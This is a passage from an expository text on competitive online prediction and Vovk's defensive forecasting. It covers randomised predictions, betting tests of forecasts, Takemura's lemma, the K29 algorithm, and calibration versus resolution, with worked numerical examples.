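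The proof generalises the two examples. If the set is not convex, it contains two points $B_1$ and $B_2$ with a point $Q$ between them that lies outside the set. The line from the origin through $Q$, extended beyond $Q$, first meets the set at a point $A$. If a prediction had a loss smaller than the corresponding coordinate of $A$ for every outcome, $A$ would lie inside the set and not on its edge. So for each prediction Reality can choose an outcome for which Predictor's loss is at least the corresponding coordinate of $A$. Since $A$ is $Q$ multiplied by a constant greater than 1, Predictor's loss exceeds a weighted average of the two constants' losses by at least that factor.

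For the square root loss, $Q$ is $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $A$ is the point $(0.707, 0.707)$ on the circle. For 0/1 loss, $A$ is $(1,1)$. In both cases, the coordinates of $A$ equal the loss per round that Reality forced above.

Convexity of the set is also enough for universal consistency if the data and prediction spaces are compact metric spaces and the loss is bounded. Kalnishkan and Vyugin show that their algorithm can handle a countable list of experts, and such a list can contain continuous rules arbitrarily close to every continuous rule.

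A convex loss on a convex prediction space always gives a convex set, but some non-convex losses do too. One example is the loss $|y - \gamma^2|$, with predictions $\gamma$ in $[0,1]$ and outcomes $y$ equal to 0 or 1. When $y = 1$, the loss is $1 - \gamma^2$, which is not convex in $\gamma$. But $\gamma^2$ takes every value from 0 to 1, so the set is the same as for absolute loss. Predictor can therefore run an algorithm for absolute loss and announce the square root of each of its predictions. This shows that Vovk's convexity condition is sufficient for a deterministic algorithm but not necessary.

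Logarithmic loss shows that the compact-type condition is not necessary either. Its set of superpredictions is convex, and Predictor can even keep its regret against a finite list of experts below a constant.

### Restoring convexity by randomising

Let Predictor announce a distribution $\pi$ over predictions. Its expected loss is

$$\bar\lambda(x, \pi, y) = \int_\Gamma \lambda(x, g, y)\, \pi(dg).$$

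For any loss function, if Predictor mixes two distributions in some proportion, the expected loss is the average of their expected losses, weighted in the same proportion. The expected loss is therefore linear in the distribution $\pi$, and hence convex. The set of all distributions is also convex, even if the original predictions were just 0 and 1.

Under 0/1 loss, a distribution is a number $p$, the probability of predicting 1. The expected loss is $p$ if the outcome is 0 and $1 - p$ if it is 1, which is the absolute loss $|y - p|$. Tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of $1/2$ whatever the outcome, so Reality can no longer force a loss of 1.

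Geometrically, randomising has essentially the same effect as taking the convex hull of the set, as Kalnishkan and Vyugin note. For the square root loss, the result is again the set for absolute loss. Instead of predicting a number $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, Predictor does better to predict 1 with probability $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then $\gamma$ or $1-\gamma$, depending on the outcome, instead of the larger $\sqrt{\gamma}$ or $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 1/2$, it falls from 0.707 to 0.5.

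The deterministic theorem does not directly cover the game in which the predictions are distributions, because if the original prediction space is infinite, the vector space that contains the distributions is not a Fréchet space under the usual notion of convergence. Vovk therefore repeats the argument for distributions.

### More rivals to compete with

Randomising also solves a problem with the rival rules. On an interval, or any other connected data space (one that does not split into separate pieces), a continuous deterministic rule that can predict only 0 or 1 must be constant, because changing its prediction would require a jump. If the rival rules were all deterministic, universal consistency would therefore require very little on such a space.

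A randomised rule assigns each datum a distribution, which can change gradually from one datum to another. For example, a rule could predict rain with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a cloud cover of 0.2 to 1 at 0.8. Vovk shows that for any finite set of data and any choice of distributions for them, some continuous randomised rule gives exactly those distributions. The rule can use tent-shaped functions around the data, with a default distribution in the gaps.

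"Continuous" here refers to weak convergence. Distributions converge weakly to a limit if the average of every bounded continuous function under them converges to its average under the limit. For instance, the distribution concentrated at $1/n$ converges weakly to the one concentrated at 0. Every continuous deterministic rule is therefore also a continuous randomised rule, so the randomised theorem covers both kinds of rule.

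Vovk calls the shortage of continuous deterministic rules "more apparent than real", because with two outcomes one can take the edge of the superprediction set as the prediction space. Under 0/1 loss, a rule could then move continuously along the L-shaped edge from predicting 0 to predicting 1, passing through $(1,1)$, a prediction that is wrong whatever happens. This allows a wider range of continuous rules, but deterministic predictors still fail for the reason Cover's example shows.

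Even if Predictor randomises, its rivals must still be continuous. In the game with thresholds, Reality can always choose the bit to which Predictor assigns the lower probability. Predictor's expected 0/1 loss is then at least $1/2$ per round, while some threshold rule is always right.

### What Reality may know

Randomising helps Predictor only if Reality must announce the outcome before seeing the draw. Reality may see Predictor's distribution beforehand, but if it also saw the draw, it could announce the other bit and Cover's example would apply again.

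Shalev-Shwartz allows the adversary (Reality) to know the predictor's strategy and all its earlier draws, but not the current one. An adversary that uses earlier draws is called adaptive, and one that fixes all its moves in advance is called oblivious. As *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out, the distinction does not matter for deterministic algorithms, since an adversary that knows the algorithm can work out all its predictions beforehand.

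A randomised algorithm should make an independent draw in each round. Suppose Predictor tosses one fair coin before the game and repeats that prediction forever. Against any fixed sequence of bits, its expected loss is $1/2$ per round, the same as with a new coin each time. But an adaptive Reality knows every later prediction once it sees the first, so it can make Predictor wrong in all later rounds. With independent draws, Reality can learn nothing about the next toss from past ones. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning (2016)* uses a result by Marcus Hutter and Jan Poland to show that, when the draws are independent, a bound on expected regret against oblivious adversaries is enough for adaptive ones too.

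### From expected to actual losses

Write $\pi_n$ for Predictor's distribution in round $n$ and $g_n$ for the prediction it draws. A rival rule $D$ also draws a prediction $d_n$ from its distribution $D(x_n)$. All the draws are independent. A randomised algorithm is universally consistent if, for every continuous randomised rule $D$ and whenever the data and outcomes stay in compact sets,

$$\limsup_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(\lambda(x_n, g_n, y_n) - \lambda(x_n, d_n, y_n)\bigr) \le 0 \quad \text{almost surely}.$$

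"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random draws of Predictor and the rival rule, not over the data and outcomes. Exceptions are possible, such as a fair coin that gives the wrong prediction in every round, but together they have probability zero.

Vovk first shows that Predictor's average expected loss is, in the long run, no greater than the rival's. This step involves no luck and holds on every sequence with data and outcomes in compact sets. He then uses the law of the iterated logarithm to compare expected losses with actual ones. If the losses never exceed $c$ in absolute value, then with probability one

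$$\limsup_{N \to \infty} \frac{\left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(\lambda(x_n, g_n, y_n) - \bar\lambda(x_n, \pi_n, y_n)\bigr)\right|}{\sqrt{2c^2 N \ln\ln N}} \le 1.$$

The same holds for the rival's draws. In the long run, luck can therefore change either total by little more than $\sqrt{2c^2 N \ln\ln N}$. For $c = 1$ and a million rounds, this is about 2,300, or 0.0023 per round. The average effect of luck goes to zero, so the inequality for expected losses also holds for actual losses. The strong law of large numbers would be enough for this conclusion, but the law of the iterated logarithm also says how large the deviations can be. (A bound for a fixed number of rounds requires a different inequality.)

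The law requires bounded losses, but a rival may occasionally draw an enormous prediction. In the paper on stationary strategies, Vovk therefore replaces the rival with an improved version. Whenever the improved rival draws a prediction far from the centre, it may switch to the default prediction, which has a smaller loss. Its losses are bounded and never greater than the original's, so a predictor that does as well as the improved rival also does as well as the original.

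### How often is a coin really needed?

Vovk suspects that Predictor would rarely need to randomise against a neutral Reality, one that is not trying to make it fail. In his construction, Predictor first makes a probability forecast for the next outcome and then chooses a prediction with nearly the smallest expected loss. If the forecast probability of rain is 0.7 and the loss is 0/1, the best choice is to predict rain outright, with an expected loss of 0.3. Randomising by predicting rain with probability 0.7 would have an expected loss of $0.7 \cdot 0.3 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.42$. Randomising only makes sense near a forecast of $1/2$, where predicting rain and predicting no rain have almost the same expected loss. There is no reason to expect the weather to keep the forecasts near $1/2$, as an opponent could.

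Vovk leaves this intuition to be formalised. A theorem would first need a definition of "neutral", for example that the outcomes come from a random process that ignores the predictions. But neutrality alone does not keep forecasts away from ties, since good forecasts of fair coin flips are always close to $1/2$. The theorem would also have to assume that the true probabilities are rarely close to a tie and that the forecasts approach these probabilities.

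In a simple case, the forecasts approach the true probabilities. Suppose the data stay in a compact set and the outcomes are independent given the data, with a probability of rain $\eta(x_n)$ that depends continuously on the datum. Vovk's forecasts $p_n$ guarantee that the errors $y_n - p_n$, weighted by any continuous function of the datum and the forecast, average out to zero. With the weight $\eta(x_n) - p_n$, this implies that the average of $(\eta(x_n) - p_n)^2$ goes to zero with probability one. If $\eta(x_n)$ is rarely close to $1/2$, then the forecasts are also rarely close to $1/2$, and Predictor is almost deterministic in all but a small share of rounds.

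Predictor could even stop randomising in this case and predict rain whenever $p_n \ge 1/2$. A wrong choice then raises the expected loss above that of the best prediction by at most $2|\eta(x_n) - p_n|$, and the average of this also goes to zero. This works even for a fair coin, where all the forecasts are close to $1/2$, because both predictions are then equally good.

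## How can forecasts be made that pass a given test whatever happens?

The previous section ended with forecasts whose errors, weighted by any continuous function of the datum and the forecast, are guaranteed to average out to zero. Reality sees each forecast before announcing the outcome, so it is not obvious that such forecasts can be made. In Vovk's method, called defensive forecasting, we imagine a gambler who would get rich if the errors failed to average out, and we choose each forecast so that the gambler's next bet cannot win.

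### Testing forecasts by betting

Vovk distinguishes decisions from statements. A figure for tomorrow's demand is a decision, and a loss function measures how good it was. A 70% probability of rain is a statement about the world, which evidence can discredit. One dry day is not enough to do so, and the question is how much evidence is. Vovk answers it with a game in which Forecaster takes Predictor's place and a gambler called Skeptic tests the forecasts. Each round has four moves:

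1. Reality announces a datum $x_n$.
2. Forecaster announces a probability distribution $P_n$ over outcomes.
3. Skeptic chooses a payoff $f_n(y)$ whose expected value under $P_n$ is at most zero.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$, and Skeptic's capital changes by $f_n(y_n)$.

Forecaster should be willing to give Skeptic any payoff whose expected value is zero or negative under Forecaster's own probabilities. If the outcome $y_n$ is 0 or 1 and $p_n$ is the forecast probability of 1, every payoff with expected value zero has the form $s_n(y_n - p_n)$. Skeptic buys $s_n$ tickets at the price $p_n$, each of which pays 1 if the outcome is 1. If $s_n$ is negative, he sells tickets instead.

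Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and may not make a bet that could take it below zero. If he still multiplies his capital many times over, that is evidence against the forecasts. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, give two reasons to trust this criterion. If the forecasts are the true conditional probabilities, the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$, by Doob's inequality. Conversely, Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for every event with a probability below $\epsilon$ under the forecaster's theory, Skeptic has a strategy that brings his capital above $1/\epsilon$, and keeps it there in the long run, whenever the event happens. Any conventional statistical test, which rejects a theory when something very improbable occurs, therefore has a corresponding betting strategy.

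Suppose Forecaster gives a 50% probability of rain every day, and Skeptic always buys $s_n$ tickets, where $s_n$ is 0.4 times his current capital. Each rainy day multiplies his capital by 1.2 and each dry day by 0.8. If it rains on 70 of 100 days, he ends up with $1.2^{70} \cdot 0.8^{30} \approx 432$ times his initial capital. If the true probability of rain had been 50% each day, the chance of his capital ever growing that much would have been at most about 1 in 432.

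Skeptic can also run several tests at once. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, point out that he can divide his initial capital among several strategies, even infinitely many, and his total capital will grow to infinity whenever the capital in one of them does. Forecaster then faces only one combined strategy. However, a strategy that starts with a thousandth of the capital takes longer to produce convincing evidence.

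### Showing the bet before the forecast

Skeptic bets after seeing the forecast, which seems to leave Forecaster at his mercy. But a test chosen in advance is a strategy, and a strategy specifies what Skeptic would bet for every possible forecast. Forecaster can work out these bets before choosing. Vovk therefore reverses the order of moves. After the datum, Skeptic announces a function $S_n(p)$, the number of tickets he will buy if the forecast is $p$. Forecaster then chooses $p_n$, Reality announces $y_n$, and Skeptic gains

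$$S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n).$$

Akimichi Takemura observed in 2004 that if $S_n$ is continuous, Forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from rising. The proof for binary outcomes is short:

- If $S_n(p) = 0$ for some $p$, forecast that $p$. Skeptic then buys nothing.
- If $S_n(p)$ is positive for every $p$, forecast 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that can never pay more than 1.
- If $S_n(p)$ is negative for every $p$, forecast 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

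These are the only cases because, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another is zero somewhere between them.

The argument does not depend on Reality's move, so it makes no difference what Reality knows or wants. Skeptic may go into debt, and he may change his strategy from round to round as long as he shows each function before the forecast.

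Passing a single test can be very easy, so how useful the forecasts are depends on the test. If Skeptic always stakes 0.4 times his capital on rain, $S_n$ is positive whatever the forecast, and Forecaster can pass by forecasting rain with certainty every day. This test detects only whether rain is more frequent than forecast, which cannot happen with these forecasts.

### More than two outcomes

If there are many possible outcomes, Skeptic announces a payoff $F_n(y, P)$ for each outcome $y$ and each forecast $P$. Its expected value $\int F_n(y, P)\,P(dy)$ must be at most zero for every $P$. Vovk assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space and that $F_n$ is lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point can jump below the values nearby but not above them. Every continuous function has this property. Forecaster needs a distribution $P^*$ such that $F_n(y, P^*) \le 0$ for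 all $y$.

A minimax theorem of the mathematician Ky Fan takes over from the intermediate value theorem. Let

$$\phi(Q, P) = \int F_n(y, P)\,Q(dy)$$

be Skeptic's expected gain if Forecaster announces $P$ but Reality draws the outcome from $Q$. The theorem concerns functions on a compact convex set that are linear in $Q$ and lower semicontinuous in $P$. It states that some $P^*$ satisfies

$$\phi(Q, P^*) \le \sup_P \phi(P, P) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

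The right-hand side is at most zero because $\phi(P, P)$ is Skeptic's expected payoff under the forecast $P$. If $Q$ gives a single outcome $y$ probability 1, the left-hand side is $F_n(y, P^*)$, so Skeptic gains nothing from any outcome.

Two of the theorem's conditions hold automatically, because the set of distributions is convex and an expected value is linear in the distribution. Lower semicontinuity ensures that if Skeptic can't gain at forecasts that converge to a limit, Skeptic can't gain at the limit either. Compactness ensures that the search for $P^*$ has a limit.

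The lemma can fail without compactness. Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and Skeptic's payoff is $g(y) = 1 - 1/y$ minus the expected value of $g$ under the forecast, so that the expected payoff is zero. The expected value of $g$ is below 1 for every forecast, so Reality can always announce a number large enough for Skeptic to gain. If we add "infinity" as an outcome with $g = 1$, the space becomes compact, and Forecaster can prevent any gain by forecasting infinity with certainty. When the outcomes stay in a compact set that Forecaster does not know in advance, Vovk again uses the method of switching to ever larger sets.

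*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves a version in which outcomes are vectors, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, and the forecast is a mean value instead of a distribution.

### Levin's neutral measure

A 1976 result by Leonid Levin, of Kolmogorov's school, anticipated the lemma. Levin's forecaster makes only one forecast, a distribution $P$ for an entire infinite sequence of outcomes $\omega$. A test of randomness is a nonnegative lower semicontinuous function $t(\omega, P)$ whose expected value under $P$ is at most 1, for every $P$. One can think of $t(\omega, P)$ as what a gambler gets back for a stake of 1. It exceeds a large number $C$ with probability at most $1/C$ under $P$, so a large value discredits $P$. Levin proved that for each test some $P$ satisfies $t(\omega, P) \le 1$ for every sequence $\omega$. The proof above works here too, with $t - 1$ as the payoff.

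*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) reproduces Levin's original proof, which is illustrated here with three outcomes. The forecasts form a triangle, and each corner gives probability 1 to one outcome. Each outcome has a colour, and a forecast has that colour if Skeptic gains nothing when the outcome occurs. A forecast can have several colours. Skeptic's expected payoff under the forecast is not positive, so there is at least one outcome with positive probability on which Skeptic doesn't gain. Each corner therefore has the colour of its outcome, each point on an edge has the colour of at least one end, and each point inside has at least one of the three colours. By a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, some point has all three colours, and with this forecast Skeptic gains nothing whichever outcome occurs. Compactness extends the argument from finitely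 many outcomes to infinitely many.

Levin's theorem is most striking for a universal test, one that is at least as strict as every other test up to a constant factor. Here the tests are those whose values an algorithm can approximate from below. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) constructs a universal test by listing all functions that algorithms can approximate in this way, trimming those whose expected value is too large, and adding them up with shrinking weights. A distribution that passes a universal test is a neutral measure. Every sequence looks random with respect to it, including $0, 0, 0, \ldots$

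No algorithm can compute a neutral measure. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (Canel, 2026) proves this by adapting an argument by Reimann and Slaman. Suppose an algorithm could compute the measure's probability for every finite string of outcomes. A second algorithm could then start with the empty string and, in step $s$, search through longer and longer extensions of the current string until it found one with probability below $2^{-s}$. Such an extension always exists, because the probabilities of the $2^k$ possible ways to add $k$ bits sum to at most 1. The strings grow into a computable infinite sequence that has probability zero under the measure. A test can run the same algorithm and reject the measure if the outcomes follow this sequence, so the measure is not neutral. *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* (Peter Gács) shows that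 in general a neutral measure can't even be approximated from below.

Vovk avoids the problem by requiring less of Forecaster, who has to pass only one computable test, not all of them, and forecast only the next outcome. Forecaster also doesn't have to assign probabilities to the data, as a single distribution over the whole sequence would.

### An algorithm for binary outcomes

To turn the lemma into an algorithm, we need a test. Let $\Phi(x, p)$ be a vector of features, numbers that describe the datum and the forecast and depend continuously on $p$. Its first coordinate might be 1, for example, and its second might be $p$. After $N$ rounds, the summed errors are

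$$V_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - p_n)\,\Phi(x_n, p_n).$$

If $V_N$ is small compared with $N$, the errors average out for each feature. The inner product $\langle u, v \rangle$ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates, and the squared norm $\|v\|^2 = \langle v, v \rangle$ is the square of the vector's length. In round $n$, Skeptic bets that past errors will continue:

$$S_n(p) = \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} (y_s - p_s)\,\langle \Phi(x_s, p_s), \Phi(x_n, p) \rangle = \langle V_{n-1}, \Phi(x_n, p) \rangle.$$

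If past forecasts were too low in situations like the present one, $S_n(p)$ tends to be positive and Skeptic buys tickets. Forecaster responds as follows:

- If $S_n(1) \ge 0$, forecast 1.
- Otherwise, if $S_n(0) \le 0$, forecast 0.
- Otherwise, forecast a root, a number $p$ with $S_n(p) = 0$.

In the last case, $S_n$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it has a root, which one can find by repeatedly halving the interval. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) calls this procedure "anticorrelation search". The procedure ensures that $(y_n - p_n)S_n(p_n) \le 0$ for both possible outcomes.

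The guarantee follows by expanding a square. Adding one round to the summed errors gives

$$\|V_n\|^2 = \|V_{n-1}\|^2 + 2(y_n - p_n)S_n(p_n) + (y_n - p_n)^2\,\|\Phi(x_n, p_n)\|^2.$$

The middle term is never positive, so we can drop it. Starting from $V_0 = 0$ and applying the inequality in each round, we get

$$\|V_N\|^2 \le \sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - p_n)^2\,\|\Phi(x_n, p_n)\|^2.$$

If no feature vector is longer than $M$, the right-hand side is at most $M^2 N$, so the average error vector $V_N/N$ has norm at most $M/\sqrt{N}$. The dropped middle terms sum to twice Skeptic's total gain, so the inequality just means that he has not won anything.

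Vovk and colleagues call the algorithm K29, after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. In that proof, the forecasts are true probabilities and the middle terms have expected value zero. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the norm of the average error vector is at most $M/\sqrt{N\delta}$. For 99% probability, this is ten times the bound that K29 satisfies on every sequence.

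Suppose we run the algorithm with the features $(1, p)$ and no data, and the outcomes are 1, 0 and 1. In round 1 there are no past errors, so $S_1$ is zero everywhere and any forecast will do. We choose $1/2$.

| Round | $S_n(p)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Summed errors $V_n$ | Squared norm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | 1/2 | 1 | $(1/2,\ 1/4)$ | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | $1/2 + p/4$ | 1 | 0 | $(-1/2,\ -3/4)$ | 0.8125 | 2.3125 |
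| 3 | $-1/2 - 3p/4$ | 0 | 1 | $(1/2,\ -3/4)$ | 0.8125 | 3.3125 |
| 4 | $1/2 - 3p/4$ | 2/3 | | | | |

After the first outcome, the forecasts have been too low, so the algorithm forecasts 1. After the second, they have been too high, so it forecasts 0. Before round 4, the errors sum to $1/2$, so the forecasts have been slightly too low overall. But the errors weighted by the forecast sum to $-3/4$, because high forecasts have been too high. Skeptic would therefore buy tickets at a low forecast and sell them at a high one. He would do neither at $2/3$, so the algorithm forecasts $2/3$. The features $(1, p)$ never have a norm above $\sqrt{2}$, so after 10,000 rounds the average error and the average forecast-weighted error are each at most 0.014 in absolute value, whatever the outcomes.

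Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, also analyses a variant called K29*, which adds the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Phi(x_n, p)\|^2(1 - 2p)$ to $S_n(p)$. This pulls the forecasts towards $1/2$. In the example they become 0.5, 0.90, 0.065 and 0.65, and the first no longer needs a special choice. The term comes from the identity

$$(y - p)^2 = p(1-p) + (1 - 2p)(y - p),$$

which holds when $y$ is 0 or 1. It lets Vovk replace $(y_n - p_n)^2$ with $p_n(1 - p_n)$ in the bound. Since $p_n(1 - p_n)$ is at most $1/4$, the norm of the average error vector is then at most $M/(2\sqrt{N})$.

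Vovk proves that no forecaster can guarantee a better bound than K29* does. If Reality chose 1 with probability $p_n$, the squared norm would grow by exactly $p_n(1-p_n)\|\Phi(x_n, p_n)\|^2$ on average. At least one of the two outcomes must therefore increase it by at least that much, and Reality can announce that outcome.

The same inequality holds for general outcomes when $(y_n - p_n)\Phi(x_n, p_n)$ is replaced by the difference between a vector $\Phi(x_n, P_n, y_n)$ and its expected value under the forecast, and the forecasts come from Takemura's lemma. Perdomo and Recht use a still more general form, which starts from any bounded vector $F(x, p, y)$ that one would like to be small on average. If in each round a forecast can be chosen so that the inner product of $F$ with the sum of its past values is at most zero for every outcome, the same calculation shows that the average of $F$ shrinks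 like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

### Why the test must be continuous

In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid published examples that defeat every deterministic forecaster. In Dawid's version, Reality again announces 1 if $p_n < 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. If the forecasts come from an algorithm, anyone who has it can predict this sequence perfectly, while the algorithm itself never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2.

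Vovk and Shafer describe a Skeptic who profits from this. With a current capital of $K$, he uses

$$S(p) = \frac{K}{1-p} \;\text{ if } p < 1/2, \qquad S(p) = -\frac{K}{p} \;\text{ if } p \ge 1/2.$$

He never risks more than he has, and against Dawid's Reality his capital doubles every round, exceeding a million after 20 rounds. Takemura's lemma does not apply because $S$ jumps from almost $2K$ to $-2K$ at $1/2$ without passing through zero. The usual way of checking forecasts is also discontinuous, since it sorts them into bins such as "25% to 50%" and treats 49.9% and 50% differently.

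If we replace the jump with a steep continuous ramp, the function has a root near $1/2$ and Forecaster is safe. Against Dawid's Reality, the forecasts of K29 with the features $(1, p)$ begin $0.5, 0, 1, 0, 0.4, 1, 0.05, 0.54, 0.23, 0.62$, then alternate between the two sides of $1/2$, slowly approaching it. Forecasts below $1/2$ are always followed by a 1 and those above by a 0. But Vovk and colleagues note that an observer who can measure the forecasts only to finite precision will not notice this pattern, and will see forecasts that are all about 50% and outcomes of which about half are 1.

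The case for requiring continuity is similar to the one for continuous prediction rules, because a computer that receives only approximations to a forecast can't always carry out the sharp test. Vovk and colleagues add that the betting strategies behind the classical laws of probability are continuous or easy to make continuous, and they conjecture that this holds for every natural result of the classical theory. If so, excluding sharp tests loses little. It is still a concession, since a forecast of exactly $1/2$, written as a fraction, is easy to tell apart from a smaller one.

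### Randomised forecasts

The other solution is to keep the sharp tests and randomise the forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a randomising forecaster can match forecasts to observed frequencies on any sequence, which no deterministic forecaster can do. As with randomised predictions, Reality must choose the outcome without knowing the draw.

Vovk and Shafer extended the result from frequencies to every betting test, continuous or not. Their proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, following a suggestion Sergiu Hart had made for Foster and Vohra's problem. If Reality had to choose first and gave the outcome 1 a probability of $q$, Forecaster could forecast $q$, and Skeptic's expected gain would be zero. When the forecasts come from a finite grid, the minimax theorem allows the order to be reversed. Forecaster can then use a single distribution over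 the grid that keeps Skeptic's expected gain at most slightly above zero, whichever outcome Reality chooses. A finer grid brings this bound closer to zero.

Forecaster can counter the Skeptic who doubles his capital by tossing a coin to choose between the forecasts 0.499 and 0.5. If the outcome is 1, Skeptic gains $K$ when the forecast is 0.499 and loses $K$ when it is 0.5, so his expected gain is zero. If the outcome is 0, he loses slightly less than $K$ when the forecast is 0.499 and gains $K$ when it is 0.5, so his expected gain is about $0.002K$. Forecaster can make the gap between the two forecasts smaller in each round to keep the total of these gains small.

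In his 2007 paper Vovk shows that this works in general. He smooths the discontinuous bet into a continuous one, applies the lemma to it, and draws the forecast at random from a few points close to the one the lemma gives. With finitely many outcomes, Forecaster needs at most as many points as there are outcomes, and they can be as close together as desired. But no fixed distance between them is small enough for all rounds. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that a test like Oakes' also defeats randomized forecasts whose precision has a fixed limit.

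Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, calls continuity and randomness "two very natural 'cheats'". He uses continuity, so his forecasts are deterministic. When the loss is not convex, his predictor randomises only after the forecast is made, when it uses the forecast to choose a prediction.

### Do such forecasts only correct past errors?

Forecasts that can pass a test whatever happens may seem suspicious. Vovk and Shafer themselves wonder whether to call them "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future". Perdomo and Recht accept the description and present the method as bookkeeping that corrects earlier mistakes.

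K29 with the single constant feature 1 can do very well on its test and still forecast badly. In this case $S_n$ is the sum of the past errors. Suppose Forecaster starts with 0, and later forecasts 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is not. The sum then always equals the last outcome, so Forecaster repeats that outcome. The average forecast differs from the average outcome by at most $1/N$, which is excellent on this test. But if rainy and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is wrong.

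These forecasts even do better on the test than the true probabilities. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the errors typically sum to about 50 in either direction if every forecast is $1/2$, but only to 0 or 1 if each forecast repeats the last outcome. Vovk calls this the "puzzle of the iterated logarithm", after the law that describes how large the summed errors of true probabilities get. He has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful and concludes that they must be better in other respects, but he is unsure which.

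The objection is correct that an inequality that holds for every sequence cannot contain any information about the next outcome. The forecasts can still be good, however, because correcting errors feature by feature can uncover a pattern in the data. In the earlier example, cloud cover alternates between 0.8 and 0.2, and it rains exactly on the cloudier days. With the features $(1, x)$ and a first forecast of $1/2$, K29 forecasts 1, 0 and 1 in rounds 2 to 4 and is wrong each time, which brings the summed errors to $(-0.5, 0.8)$. For a cloud cover of 0.8 this gives $S = -0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14$, so the algorithm forecasts rain. For 0.2 it gives $S = -0.5 + 0.16 = -0.34$, so it forecasts a dry day. Both forecasts are right, so the summed errors stop changing and the algorithm makes no further errors as long as the pattern lasts. A forecaster who repeats the last outcome would fail this test, because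 the sum of the errors weighted by cloud cover would grow by about 0.3 per round.

Vovk and colleagues tested a version of K29 that gives past errors more weight if they occurred at similar forecasts. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which is close to the running average. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, whereas a running average would still be near $1/4$ at the end of them. During the ones, the forecasts rose again but lingered around $1/2$, the appropriate forecast for the earlier coin tosses.

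Perdomo and Recht emphasise that whether a pattern will last is a separate question. One can compute past frequencies and prove the inequality without assuming that the future will resemble the past. It matters only to someone who wants to rely on the next forecast whether that assumption holds. Universal consistency does not require the assumption, since it compares the losses of Predictor and a rival rule on the sequence that occurred. A guarantee about past errors is enough for this comparison, provided that the features are rich enough to capture what the rival rules can exploit.

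## What must the forecasts get right?

A forecaster can pass a weak test by repeating the last outcome, so the value of the forecasts depends on which test they pass. To lead to good predictions, forecasts should agree with the observed frequencies overall, on rounds with similar forecasts, and on rounds with similar data. Vovk combines these requirements in one condition and proves that a single forecasting strategy satisfies it whatever the data and outcomes.

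### Calibration and resolution

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. In general, calibration means that the observed frequencies are close to a distribution $P^*$ on the rounds where the forecast was close to $P^*$. This should hold for every $P^*$ that occurs often enough.

Calibration is not enough for good forecasting. Suppose the outcomes are $1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots$ and the forecast probability of 1 is always $1/2$. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated because half the outcomes are 1, but forecasting $1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots$ would be much better. If the datum shows whether the round is odd or even, the forecasts ignore it. Vovk says that such forecasts lack resolution. Forecasts have good resolution if, on the rounds where the datum was close to a given $x^*$, the average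 forecast is close to the observed frequencies. The forecasts here fail this condition on the odd rounds, where the average forecast is $1/2$ but every outcome is 1.

Resolution is not enough either. If there are no data, all rounds belong to one group. If the outcomes also alternate between 0 and 1, a forecaster who always repeats the last outcome has good resolution, because forecasts and outcomes both average $1/2$ in the long run, but every forecast after the first is wrong.

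Forecasts can have both properties and still be badly wrong. In the next example, the datum is the wind direction, and the same six rounds repeat forever.

| Wind | Forecast probability of rain | Rounds per cycle | Outcome | Sum of errors (outcome minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1/3 | 1 | rain | 2/3 |
| West | 1/3 | 2 | dry | −2/3 |
| East | 2/3 | 1 | dry | −2/3 |
| West | 2/3 | 2 | rain | 2/3 |

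It rains on one of the three days with a forecast of $1/3$ and on two of the three days with a forecast of $2/3$, so the calibration is perfect. The forecasts average $1/2$ for each wind direction, and it rains on half the days with each wind, so the resolution is perfect too. But anyone who knows both the wind and the forecast can predict the weather without error. After a forecast of $1/3$, it rains exactly when the wind is from the east, and after a forecast of $2/3$, exactly when it is from the west.

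Vovk's joint condition, "calibration-cum-resolution", rules this out by requiring the forecasts to agree with the observed frequencies on the rounds where the datum and the forecast were both similar to a given pair $(x^*, P^*)$.

Research on fairness later developed similar ideas, because predictions about people should be accurate within each group and not just on average. In that field, resolution corresponds to multiaccuracy and the joint condition to multicalibration. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, find that multiaccuracy alone is rather weak, but that adding ordinary calibration is enough for several results that previously required multicalibration. One of these is agnostic learning, which means doing nearly as well as the best rule in a class without assuming that any of its rules is good. Some purposes therefore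 need less than the joint condition. The forecasts in the table have both calibration and resolution but don't satisfy the joint condition.

### One average for all three

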